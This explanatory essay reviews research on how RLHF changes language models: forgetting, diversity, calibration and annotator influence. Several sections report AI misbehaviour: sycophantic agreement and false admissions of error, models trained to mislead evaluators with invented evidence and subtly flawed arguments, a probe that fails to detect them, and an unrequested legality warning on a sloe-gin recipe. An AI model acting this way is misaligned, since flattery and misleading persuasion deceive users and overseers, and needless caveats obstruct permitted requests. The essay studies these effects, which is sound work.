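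They also generated 16 responses to each prompt with the supervised model and used the reward model to pick the best. This method did better than the reinforcement-learning policy on summaries but worse on instructions. A developer can therefore get some of the benefit of human comparisons without changing the policy, but has to generate 16 responses for each one used.

### What the policy forgets

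Ouyang and colleagues also tested InstructGPT on public benchmarks unrelated to their customers' requests. After reinforcement learning, its scores fell below GPT-3's on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. They call such a loss an "alignment tax" because it gives developers a reason to prefer the original model.

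They tried two remedies. Increasing the KL penalty lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD. Mixing reinforcement learning with next-token training on the kind of text GPT-3 was first trained on reduced the declines in score on every test, with little effect on annotators' preferences. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

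A likely reason for the difference is that the penalty compares the policy with the reference policy only on the prompts used in reinforcement learning. It does little to protect behaviour on a passage of French or a reading test. Next-token training on a broad range of text covers those cases directly.

A lower score doesn't prove that the network has lost the knowledge, because the network may still encode an answer but no longer give it in the form the test expects.

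### How varied the answers are

To measure variety, researchers have a model answer the same prompt many times and compare the answers. One measure is the effective number of different answers, which is e raised to the entropy −Σ p log p. It equals 4 when four answers are equally likely and 1 when the model always gives the same one. In the shop example, it is 3.7 for the reference policy, 3.3 for the optimal policy at a β of 1, and almost exactly 1 at a β of 0.1.

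With real text, researchers also have to decide when two answers count as different. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and compared their word sequences, their similarity in meaning as scored by a separate network, and how often their sentences contradicted one another. The reinforcement-learning policy's summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning than the supervised model's, but contradicted one another about as often. The policy's summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. Best-of-16 summaries chosen by the same reward model didn't show this increase in similarity across posts, so the reward model alone can't explain it.

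Kirk and colleagues didn't test the base model, so their figures don't show how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed. They also found no clear loss of variety in the models that followed instructions, and suspected that their measures worked poorly on long answers.

When they raised β, both quality and variety fell. The drop in quality was expected, but a larger β should hold the policy closer to the supervised model and so preserve more of its variety. The loss of variety suggests that the training had not reached the optimum that the formula describes.

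Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did include the base model. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks. Olmo 3's training relied very little on annotators. Other language models wrote the examples for supervised fine-tuning, models apparently wrote or judged the comparisons for DPO, and programs checked the answers in reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

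| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before it answers | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, trained straight from the base model | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from copying examples. It was largest for Think, whose examples came from only two other models. Instruct learned from a wider range of sources and kept more variety at that stage, but the two aren't directly comparable because Instruct's developers started from the Think model and partly reversed its earlier loss of variety.

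Reinforcement learning reduced variety much less here than in Kirk and colleagues' experiment. The type of reward may explain part of the difference. A program that checks answers gives every correct answer the full reward, however it is worded, while a reward model trained on comparisons almost always scores one response above another. Within RL-Zero, the version rewarded for following a required format kept 99% of the base model's variety, while the version rewarded for passing code tests kept 88%. But the two studies also differ in their tasks, models and use of a KL penalty, which Olmo 3's reinforcement learning did not include.

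Some of the lost variety was mistakes. To find out how much, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the drop remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. The share that remained was 57% to 64% for mathematics and 83% for instructions with checkable requirements.

Stories have no correct answer, so this method can't be applied to them. The base model wrote the equivalent of 6.9 different stories in 16 attempts, and the finished Think and Instruct models wrote about 2.6. A language model acting as judge still preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. The Think model's wording became far more varied while its plots and themes converged, so someone who counted distinct phrases would have wrongly concluded that the stories had become more varied.

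### Whether a user can still ask for another view

A narrow range of answers may be only a default that a user can override. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether overriding still works. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each side of a cultural value, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained several models towards one side with supervised fine-tuning, and some also with DPO or reinforcement learning. The researchers set the labels themselves, without annotators, and normally made the same side win every time.

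With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions well before the end of the first pass through the data. At first they still answered from the other side when told to, but they did so less and less as training went on, even on topics left out of the training. Weakening the KL penalty had the same effect in DPO and reinforcement learning.

When Dierking and colleagues asked which option expressed the other view, the models usually failed on the same questions, so they were mostly not refusing. Training them only to identify the views restored much of their ability to follow such instructions and left the default mostly in place. The experiment doesn't show whether the ability had survived in some form or was quick to relearn. The multiple-choice format also exaggerated the loss at first, since some models that no longer picked the other option could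 still argue for it in their own words.

Developers train models for many aims at once and would rarely optimize this strongly for just one. At least one of the starting models, GPT-4.1 mini, was also already a trained assistant, so these results measure the effect of further training, not the difference from a pure predictor.

### Whether the probabilities still match the facts

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are right 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose a model is asked whether each of 100 shops opens on Sunday, 60 of which do, and it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 each time. Its favoured answer is right 60% of the time, so it is calibrated. If training with a reward for "No" raises the probability of "No" to 0.60 for every shop, the favoured answer still has a probability of 0.60 but is right only 40% of the time.

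For longer answers, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, grouped responses by meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, as would both responses beginning with "Yes" in the shop example. They sampled many responses to each question, took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence, and checked how often that answer was right. They tested models from several families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated, but models tuned to follow instructions were not.

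Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the prediction loss. If a base model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them, it could lower its loss by moving probability away from its top answers. Training should find such an easy improvement, provided the network can compute in advance how confident it will be. A reward for good answers doesn't correct overconfidence in this way, because moving more probability to the best-scoring answer keeps raising the expected reward. Only the KL penalty limits this.

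The explanation also predicts that a base model will lose calibration when it reasons at length before answering, because it can't predict its answer from the start. The tests confirmed this, so poor calibration doesn't prove that a model was trained on a reward. The tuned models had been through several kinds of training, so this comparison doesn't show how much of their loss of calibration came from human feedback.

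In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after its later training, but the released model could still be well calibrated on some material. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports results on practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. For GPT-3.5, answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. These are two different models, so we can't tell from the gap what reinforcement learning did to either.

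Later models can be poorly calibrated. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 21 percentage points for GPT-4o and 25 points for a version of Llama 3.1 trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Correcting these models' confidence with that of small base models reduced the gaps to 7 and 5 points. A developer who keeps a base model can thus recover some of the information about uncertainty that the finished assistant no longer provides.

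### Where in the response the change falls

Researchers can also compare the models one token at a time. The trained policy writes a response, and at each position they compare its probabilities for the next token with the base model's. The KL divergence for whole responses is the sum of these per-token divergences, averaged over the policy's own responses, so researchers can see how much each position contributes.

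In the shop example at a β of 1, the first word contributes about 0.08 of the total of 0.18, and the second about 0.10. A cruder method checks only whether both models have the same most likely token. It would detect a change at the first word, where "No" becomes more likely than "Yes", but none after "Yes", where "probably" was already the most likely token and its probability only rises from 0.70 to 0.86.

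Token-level and whole-response measures can lead to different conclusions about which stage of training had the larger effect. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the variety of single-token predictions and the variety of finished outputs differently. Lambert and Calandra point out that almost all evaluations are based on the entire output, although the base model was scored on individual tokens during training.

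A count of changed tokens can badly understate how much the trained policy differs from the base model. Suppose the policy begins a 200-token answer with "No" where the base model would have begun with "Yes", and the base model, given "No", would have continued the same way. The most likely token differs at only one of the 200 positions, but the user gets the opposite answer.

The amount of computation also gives a rough idea of scale. Training GPT-3 to predict text took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For the largest InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, together less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. This is one reason to suspect that most of the policy's abilities were present before reinforcement learning.

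### Whether training adds abilities or selects them

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do anything new. The usual test gives each model many attempts at a problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the base model catches up with the trained model when given enough attempts, training has mostly made the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that base models did better than models trained on checkable rewards when both had many attempts.

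Their own results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, point the same way. The rewards here were again automatically checked.

| Model | Right on a single attempt | Gain from a vote among 16 answers | At least one of 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 56% | 24 points | 94–97% |
| RL-Zero versions | 49–61% | 22–26 points | 94–97% |
| Think | 93% | 0.4 points | 94–97% |

The base model could already solve nearly every problem, but not reliably. Think's 16 answers were so alike that taking a vote among them barely improved accuracy. RL-Zero was hardly more accurate than the base model on a single attempt, so reinforcement learning can't explain much of Think's 93% accuracy. Most of it may come from copying the reasoning of two stronger models.

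More attempts can reverse a ranking. On a set of programming problems, Think solved 87.7% with one attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think solved 95.7%.

This evidence has limits. School problems that the base model can nearly always solve cannot reveal new abilities gained from training, so a test for such abilities needs problems on which the base model fails. A model can also reach a correct number through faulty reasoning, and 16 attempts give it many chances to do so.

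The theory doesn't settle the dispute either. Training under a KL penalty only selects, in the sense that it redistributes probability among texts the reference policy could already produce. But those include almost every possible text, even proofs that the policy would not write in a billion attempts.

Suppose the base model finds a solution once in 1,000 attempts. With 16 attempts it will succeed 1.6% of the time, and with 1,000 attempts 63% of the time. At a β of 1, a reward 6.9 points above that of every other response would raise the solution's probability to one half. Even if they agreed on all these measurements, someone who asks a question once would reasonably call this a new ability, while someone who can run 1,000 attempts and check them all would say that the model already had it.

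InstructGPT, which was trained with human feedback, provides a small piece of evidence. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 could also answer questions about code and work in other languages, but needed more careful prompting. GPT-3 answered one of their code questions about half the time, while InstructGPT answered such questions more reliably. Training seems to have selected behavior GPT-3 was already capable of, though Ouyang and colleagues did not measure this systematically.

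### "Just predicting the next word"

The common description of chatbots as programs that just predict the next word fits the form of their output, which RLHF leaves unchanged, but RLHF does not reward them for predicting the next word.

Dalvi (2025), in *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word*, makes this argument by going through the formula used in the last stage of InstructGPT's training. The formula combines a reward, which has nothing to do with what text usually comes next; a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a model that learned by prediction; and next-token training on ordinary text, which the developers added to limit forgetting. So even this stage included some training in prediction, and the claim that language models predict the next word is less wrong about InstructGPT than about a model trained on the reward alone.

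The formula doesn't support Dalvi's stronger claim that language models are agents that take actions of their own "will". We can say that the four answers about the shop came from a policy without supposing that the policy wanted anything.

A defender of the claim could use Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation to argue that the policy still makes predictions, but ones conditional on a good result. Existing text can't test predictions of that kind.

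Existing text can test how well a policy predicts what people write. Suppose people's real answers about shops follow the reference policy's probabilities exactly. The reference policy's average loss on them is then 1.32 per answer, the lowest any model could achieve. The optimal policy at a β of 1 has an average loss of 1.50. The reward has made the model worse at predicting what people write, and a smaller β would increase the loss further.

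## Tracing the model's behaviour back to its annotators

If a reward comes from annotators' judgments, some of the difference between the trained policy and the original predictor should depend on who the annotators were. In the shop example, we can measure how much by training the same predictor again with different annotators.

### Swapping the pool

The first pool of annotators gave one point for "No" and one for "probably". Suppose a second pool also knows that the shop closes on most Sundays but dislikes hedging, so it gives one point for "No" and one for "certainly". A third pool gives one point for "No" and doesn't care about the second word. The table shows the optimal policy for each pool, with β = 1.

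| Annotators | Answers starting with "No" | Answers ending with "certainly" |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 40% | 38% |
| First pool, which likes "probably" | 60% | 22% |
| Second pool, which likes "certainly" | 69% | 67% |
| Third pool, which doesn't mind | 64% | 43% |

Replacing the first pool with the second raises the share of "certainly" by 45 percentage points. Nothing else has changed, so the annotators account for the whole difference. They also affect the policy's answers about the shop. Both pools value "No" equally, but the second pool's policy produces it more often, because the reference policy is more likely to produce "certainly" after "No" than after "Yes".

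Comparing a model before and after training isn't enough to tell what its annotators liked. The third pool's annotators liked "No", and training the policy to favour "No" also made it produce "certainly" more often than the reference policy does. A researcher who saw that increase might wrongly conclude that these annotators liked confident answers.

The test for influence is therefore whether the behaviour changes when the annotators change and everything else stays fixed, including the base model, the prompts, the instructions, the way the reward model learns, and β. At a β of 10, the same swap would raise the probability of "certainly" only from 36% to 41%.

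With a real model, this test requires two sets of annotations and two training runs. Researchers have more often looked for a trait separately in people's judgments, in the reward model and in the policy. A trait that appears in all three may well have come from the annotators, but it can become stronger or weaker from one stage to the next.

### Length

Responses usually get longer after RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced this trait through all three stages. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons. Only one set, WebGPT, has labels from human annotators, who compared long answers to questions. Of the other two, one used votes on a technical website, and the other used pairs of responses generated by a language model, with one response in each pair meant to be better than the other.

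WebGPT's annotators slightly preferred longer answers, choosing them 55.7% of the time. The reward model's scores were tied to length much more strongly, with an average correlation of 0.72 among eight responses to the same question. PPO training increased the policy's average answer length from 100 tokens to 230. Among responses of similar length, grouped in bands of 20 tokens, only 2% of the gain in reward remained.

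One of their remedies shows that a reward model can predict the annotators' choices just as well without causing most of this growth. The researchers kept all the human comparisons and added artificial ones, in which any answer to the question, even one the annotators had rejected, counted as better than an answer to a different question. The new reward model predicted the annotators' choices slightly better than before, with 62.5% accuracy instead of 61.5%, but the correlation between its scores and length fell to 0.35. The policy trained on it wrote answers averaging 139 tokens, which eliminated 70% of the increase in length. Language models acting as judges rated these answers about as highly as the longer ones.

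In this experiment, the reward model turned the annotators' small preference for longer answers into a large one. The small preference may have been reasonable, since a longer answer can contain more information. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that annotators rated longer responses more highly until the responses became repetitive.

Singhal and colleagues also tried removing comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which suggests that it had learned little besides length. The same remedy worked well on the website votes, where the policy's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257 and the judges preferred them 57% of the time. No remedy worked on all three datasets.

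The judges may also have favoured longer answers. When Singhal and colleagues replaced the WebGPT reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target, the policy beat the supervised model 56% of the time, compared with 58% under the learned reward. A developer who looked only at win rates could hardly have told that the learned reward was measuring length.

### Confident tone

An annotator may also trust an answer because it sounds confident. Hosking and colleagues tested this by giving models hidden instructions to respond either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each response, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

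| Hidden instruction | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% of responses | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative responses contained errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, but crowdworkers reported errors in them less than a third as often. The cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims, which explains some of the difference in actual errors. Length can't explain the crowdworkers' mistake, because they reported errors less often in the longer, authoritative responses. Complicated language had no comparable effect on how many factual errors they reported.

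A separate group of crowdworkers scored the responses for overall quality, and these scores correlated strongly with how assertive the responses seemed (0.68). The correlation alone doesn't show that an assertive tone caused the high scores, because good answers may also sound confident.

Hosking and colleagues' study is good evidence about annotators but much weaker evidence about trained policies. They didn't study a reward model, but they compared Meta's Llama 2 chat model, trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, with Cohere's Command. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. But different companies built the two models on different base models, and Cohere had also trained Command on preference scores. The researchers call the result preliminary.

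Training on human feedback can also make a model sound cautious. When Hosking and colleagues asked Llama 2 how to make sloe gin, without specifying a tone, its answer included a warning that doing so "may not be legal in all jurisdictions" and a suggestion to look for alternatives. Annotators' trust in confident answers therefore can't be the only influence on how confident a model sounds. The researchers suggest using trained annotators with an incentive to be accurate, but they didn't test whether this would help.

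### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it isn't true. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

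The researchers looked for the cause in people's judgments, using 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that crowdworkers would choose a response. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no feature changed the chance by more than about 6 percentage points. The crowdworkers also favoured truthful responses.

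The reward model behind Claude 2 had a similar mixture of preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 266 common misconceptions, each paired with a persuasive response that agreed with the user and a truthful one. It scored the agreeing response higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the correction usually scored higher, though on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the mistaken beliefs, so they erred because they were persuaded rather than flattered.

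The effect on the policy was mixed. Two kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning: giving more positive feedback on work the user liked, and repeating the user's mistakes. However, the model was already sycophantic before this stage, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. The sycophancy also persisted through reinforcement learning, whereas a reward that strongly discouraged it should have removed it.

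The researchers also improved the reward model without new annotators. Before each conversation, they added a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The reward model then chose less sycophantic responses when picking the best of several. The human comparisons hadn't changed, so the reward model must have learned enough from its training to favour truthful responses more than it normally did.

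Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, object that agreement is often correct, as when a user says that Paris is in France. They had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. On a test set of 299 items, its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched those of most human judges 92% of the time. The researchers then examined three collections of comparisons.

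| Comparisons | Who chose | Preferred response agreed more | Preferred response agreed less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant data | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

In the remaining cases, the two responses agreed with the user equally. Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured agreement by 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim, but by only 3.4 points when the user made an invalid moral one. On invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena's users favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned against it by 2.3 points.

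These differences can't be attributed to the change of annotators alone, because the prompts, responses and instructions also changed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also didn't train a model on the comparisons. Annotators who reward agreement only when it is deserved could still produce a sycophantic model if most users in the data are right and the reward model learns to reward agreement in general. Paid annotators seem to have contributed to sycophancy, but their measured preference for undeserved agreement is too small and inconsistent to explain all of it.

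The best-known case of sycophancy involved ratings from ChatGPT users rather than annotators. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model began to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

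A user who clicks thumbs-up is judging a reply to their own question, often about their own ideas, and nobody has told them to look for errors. A paid annotator usually judges a reply to someone else, under written guidelines. The GPT-4o update is therefore evidence about users' ratings and the balance between rewards, not proof that paid annotators like flattery. A few expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to favourable results from a trial with users.

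### Answers that persuade without being right

The copied summaries that Ziegler and colleagues' annotators rated highly were at least accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines a more serious failure, in which people approve of more answers even though the number of correct answers does not increase.

In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned twice as much if they chose correctly. The researchers trained the model with PPO using two different reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of such arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena data.

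Approval rose by 6.0 percentage points with the first reward and by 9.4 with the second, while accuracy hardly improved. People also accepted a larger share of wrong answers after the models were trained, up from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. The evaluators' comments suggested that this happened because the trained models selected or invented supporting evidence and gave consistent arguments with subtle logical errors. Training can produce this behaviour without any intention to deceive, because it makes approved answers more likely regardless of why they were approved.

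The people who supplied the evaluations for the first reward had no time limit, yet wrong answers became more convincing by about as much as they did with the Chatbot Arena reward. This isn't a clean test of whether slower annotators help, because the two rewards differed in other ways and the final evaluators were in a hurry both times.

Wen and colleagues found a similar result in programming, where 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. Approval rose by 14.3 points, and the share of wrong programs that the students accepted rose by 18.3 points. In this experiment, the reward came from tests, not annotators. People in a trial had written only two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between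 the students themselves.

The programming result therefore shows what would happen if annotators checked programs this way, but it does not prove that real annotators taught a model this behaviour. In the reading task, the evaluators were not the people whose judgments had trained the model, which suggests that the model had found weaknesses common to many readers. Another group of hurried readers would probably have the same weaknesses, but giving people more time or better tools might remove them.

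The researchers tested one way of detecting the problem, a probe that looks for a pattern in a network's internal activity. The probe had been almost perfect at identifying flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did no better than chance on Wen and colleagues' models. A developer who had tested the probe only on the deliberately trained model would have been falsely reassured.

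### Overused words

Readers began to notice in 2024 that chatbots use words such as "delve", "intricate" and "realm" far more often than people do. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated whether annotators were responsible. They gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to the base model of Llama 3.2 and to the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions, and had each continue the text.

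The trained version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model. Its use of the verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Of 32 words that other researchers had identified as typical of chatbots, 28 were more common in the trained version. The base model's text therefore can't be the complete explanation. But Meta's training included supervised fine-tuning and safety work as well as DPO on human preferences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those preferences.

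Juzek and Ward therefore ran an experiment with human raters. They had the trained model write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts and selected 30 pairs of similar length, each with one version that contained many of the overused words and one that contained few. They recruited 400 people from countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere where English is widely used, because companies often hire annotators there. After excluding inattentive participants, they had 4,039 choices. The raters chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

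Under the Bradley–Terry model, such a slight preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.10. With β at 0.05, that gap would multiply the odds of the wordier abstract by about seven. A policy could therefore start overusing these words even if no annotator was aware of liking them.

The details fit the explanation less well. Juzek and Ward had removed all versions containing the best-known chatbot words, including "delve", because participants might recognise them, so the experiment did not directly test "delve". And when the wordier abstract contained "nuanced", the word whose use had increased most, raters chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters may have already learned to associate the word with chatbots, but that would need a separate test.

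The experiment also had no raters from elsewhere for comparison. Critics have speculated that "delve" comes from the English of annotators in Africa, but only such a comparison could show whether the preference is regional. Juzek and Ward mention age and skimming as other possible causes. Younger people may like these words, most of which were already becoming more common before chatbots, or anyone who skims an unfamiliar text may take them as a sign of quality. If skimming is the cause, hiring in different countries would not change the preference. The researchers propose a more varied workforce or rebalanced data, but they tested neither and did not train a model on the raters' choices.

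The evidence is weaker for models' favourite sentence patterns. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) argues that RLHF is probably the main cause of models' habit of rejecting one description to introduce another. It names advertising and motivational posts on the web as another source. The paper acknowledges that its measurements can't show whether RLHF or this web text is responsible, because they compare trained models with human writers and leave out the base model.

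### Opinions and culture

We might expect a change of annotators to affect a model's opinions more than its style, because people from different backgrounds may agree that an answer is too long and still disagree about religion. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to American survey questions with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed from these groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Some models trained with human feedback leaned left.

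These results describe the finished models' opinions but don't identify the source of those opinions. A political lean could have come from the annotators' own views, the company's guidelines, or the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. The researchers studied models that companies had already trained, so they couldn't change the annotators while keeping everything else the same.

The PRISM dataset provides better evidence about the judgments themselves. It links ratings of 21 language models to the profiles of 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Who takes part affects which models are rated best, but participants chose their own conversation topics, so different groups were partly rating different things. PRISM shows that the choice of participants can change the data, but not how much it would change a policy trained on that data.

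Some differences between groups may also be unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, in which people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Two pools of annotators may therefore differ by chance, so a researcher should first check how much one pool's answers vary when it is asked the same questions again.

Dierking and colleagues' experiment showed that labels can determine a model's position on cultural values. But the researchers chose those labels themselves, and real annotators would rarely be so unanimous.

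Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected, comes closest to allowing a proper swap of annotators. A developer could train one policy on the choices of annotators in one country and another on choices from a second country, using the same prompts and responses. If the opinions these policies expressed differed more than those of two policies trained on separate samples from the same country, the annotators would be the likely cause.

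### Instructions and the strength of training

Annotators can also pass on preferences that aren't their own. When they act in the role that Coyne calls extension, the traits they produce by following instructions come from the company that wrote those instructions. A developer could separate the company's preferences from the annotators' own by keeping the same annotators and changing only the guidelines.

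Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran something like the swapped-pool test, but with a language model in place of the annotators. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had another model write two sets of grading criteria for each, one favouring the value and one favouring its opposite. They then trained copies of a small Llama model with GRPO, using the same prompts and changing only the criteria.

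After 1,000 steps, models inappropriately agreed with users 39.9% of the time if they had been trained to favour the values, and 36.9% if they had been trained to favour the opposites. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values, and the average had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10. Although the requests for criteria hadn't mentioned sycophancy, the judge's criteria for social harmony included rewarding responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and with 20 randomly chosen values the differences went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that well-meant instructions can encourage sycophancy, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

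The strength of training also affects the model's behaviour, even when the annotators, their instructions and the reward model stay the same. In one of Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiments, tripling the KL penalty shortened the average answer from 230 tokens to 120. The judges preferred the shorter answers only 45% of the time, so the higher penalty removed some of the benefit of training along with the extra length.

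The training method can even change the direction of the effect. Models repeated users' mistakes less often when Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of several responses, but more often when Anthropic used it for reinforcement learning. The two cases involved different starting models and prompts, but the reward model reflected the same human judgments in both.

Some sycophancy also depends on the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, without retraining them, with and without a paragraph describing the user. Adding the description raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Earlier training, including annotators' judgments, may have made some models more sensitive to such descriptions, but developers can avoid this increase by leaving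 the description out when a user needs a factual correction.
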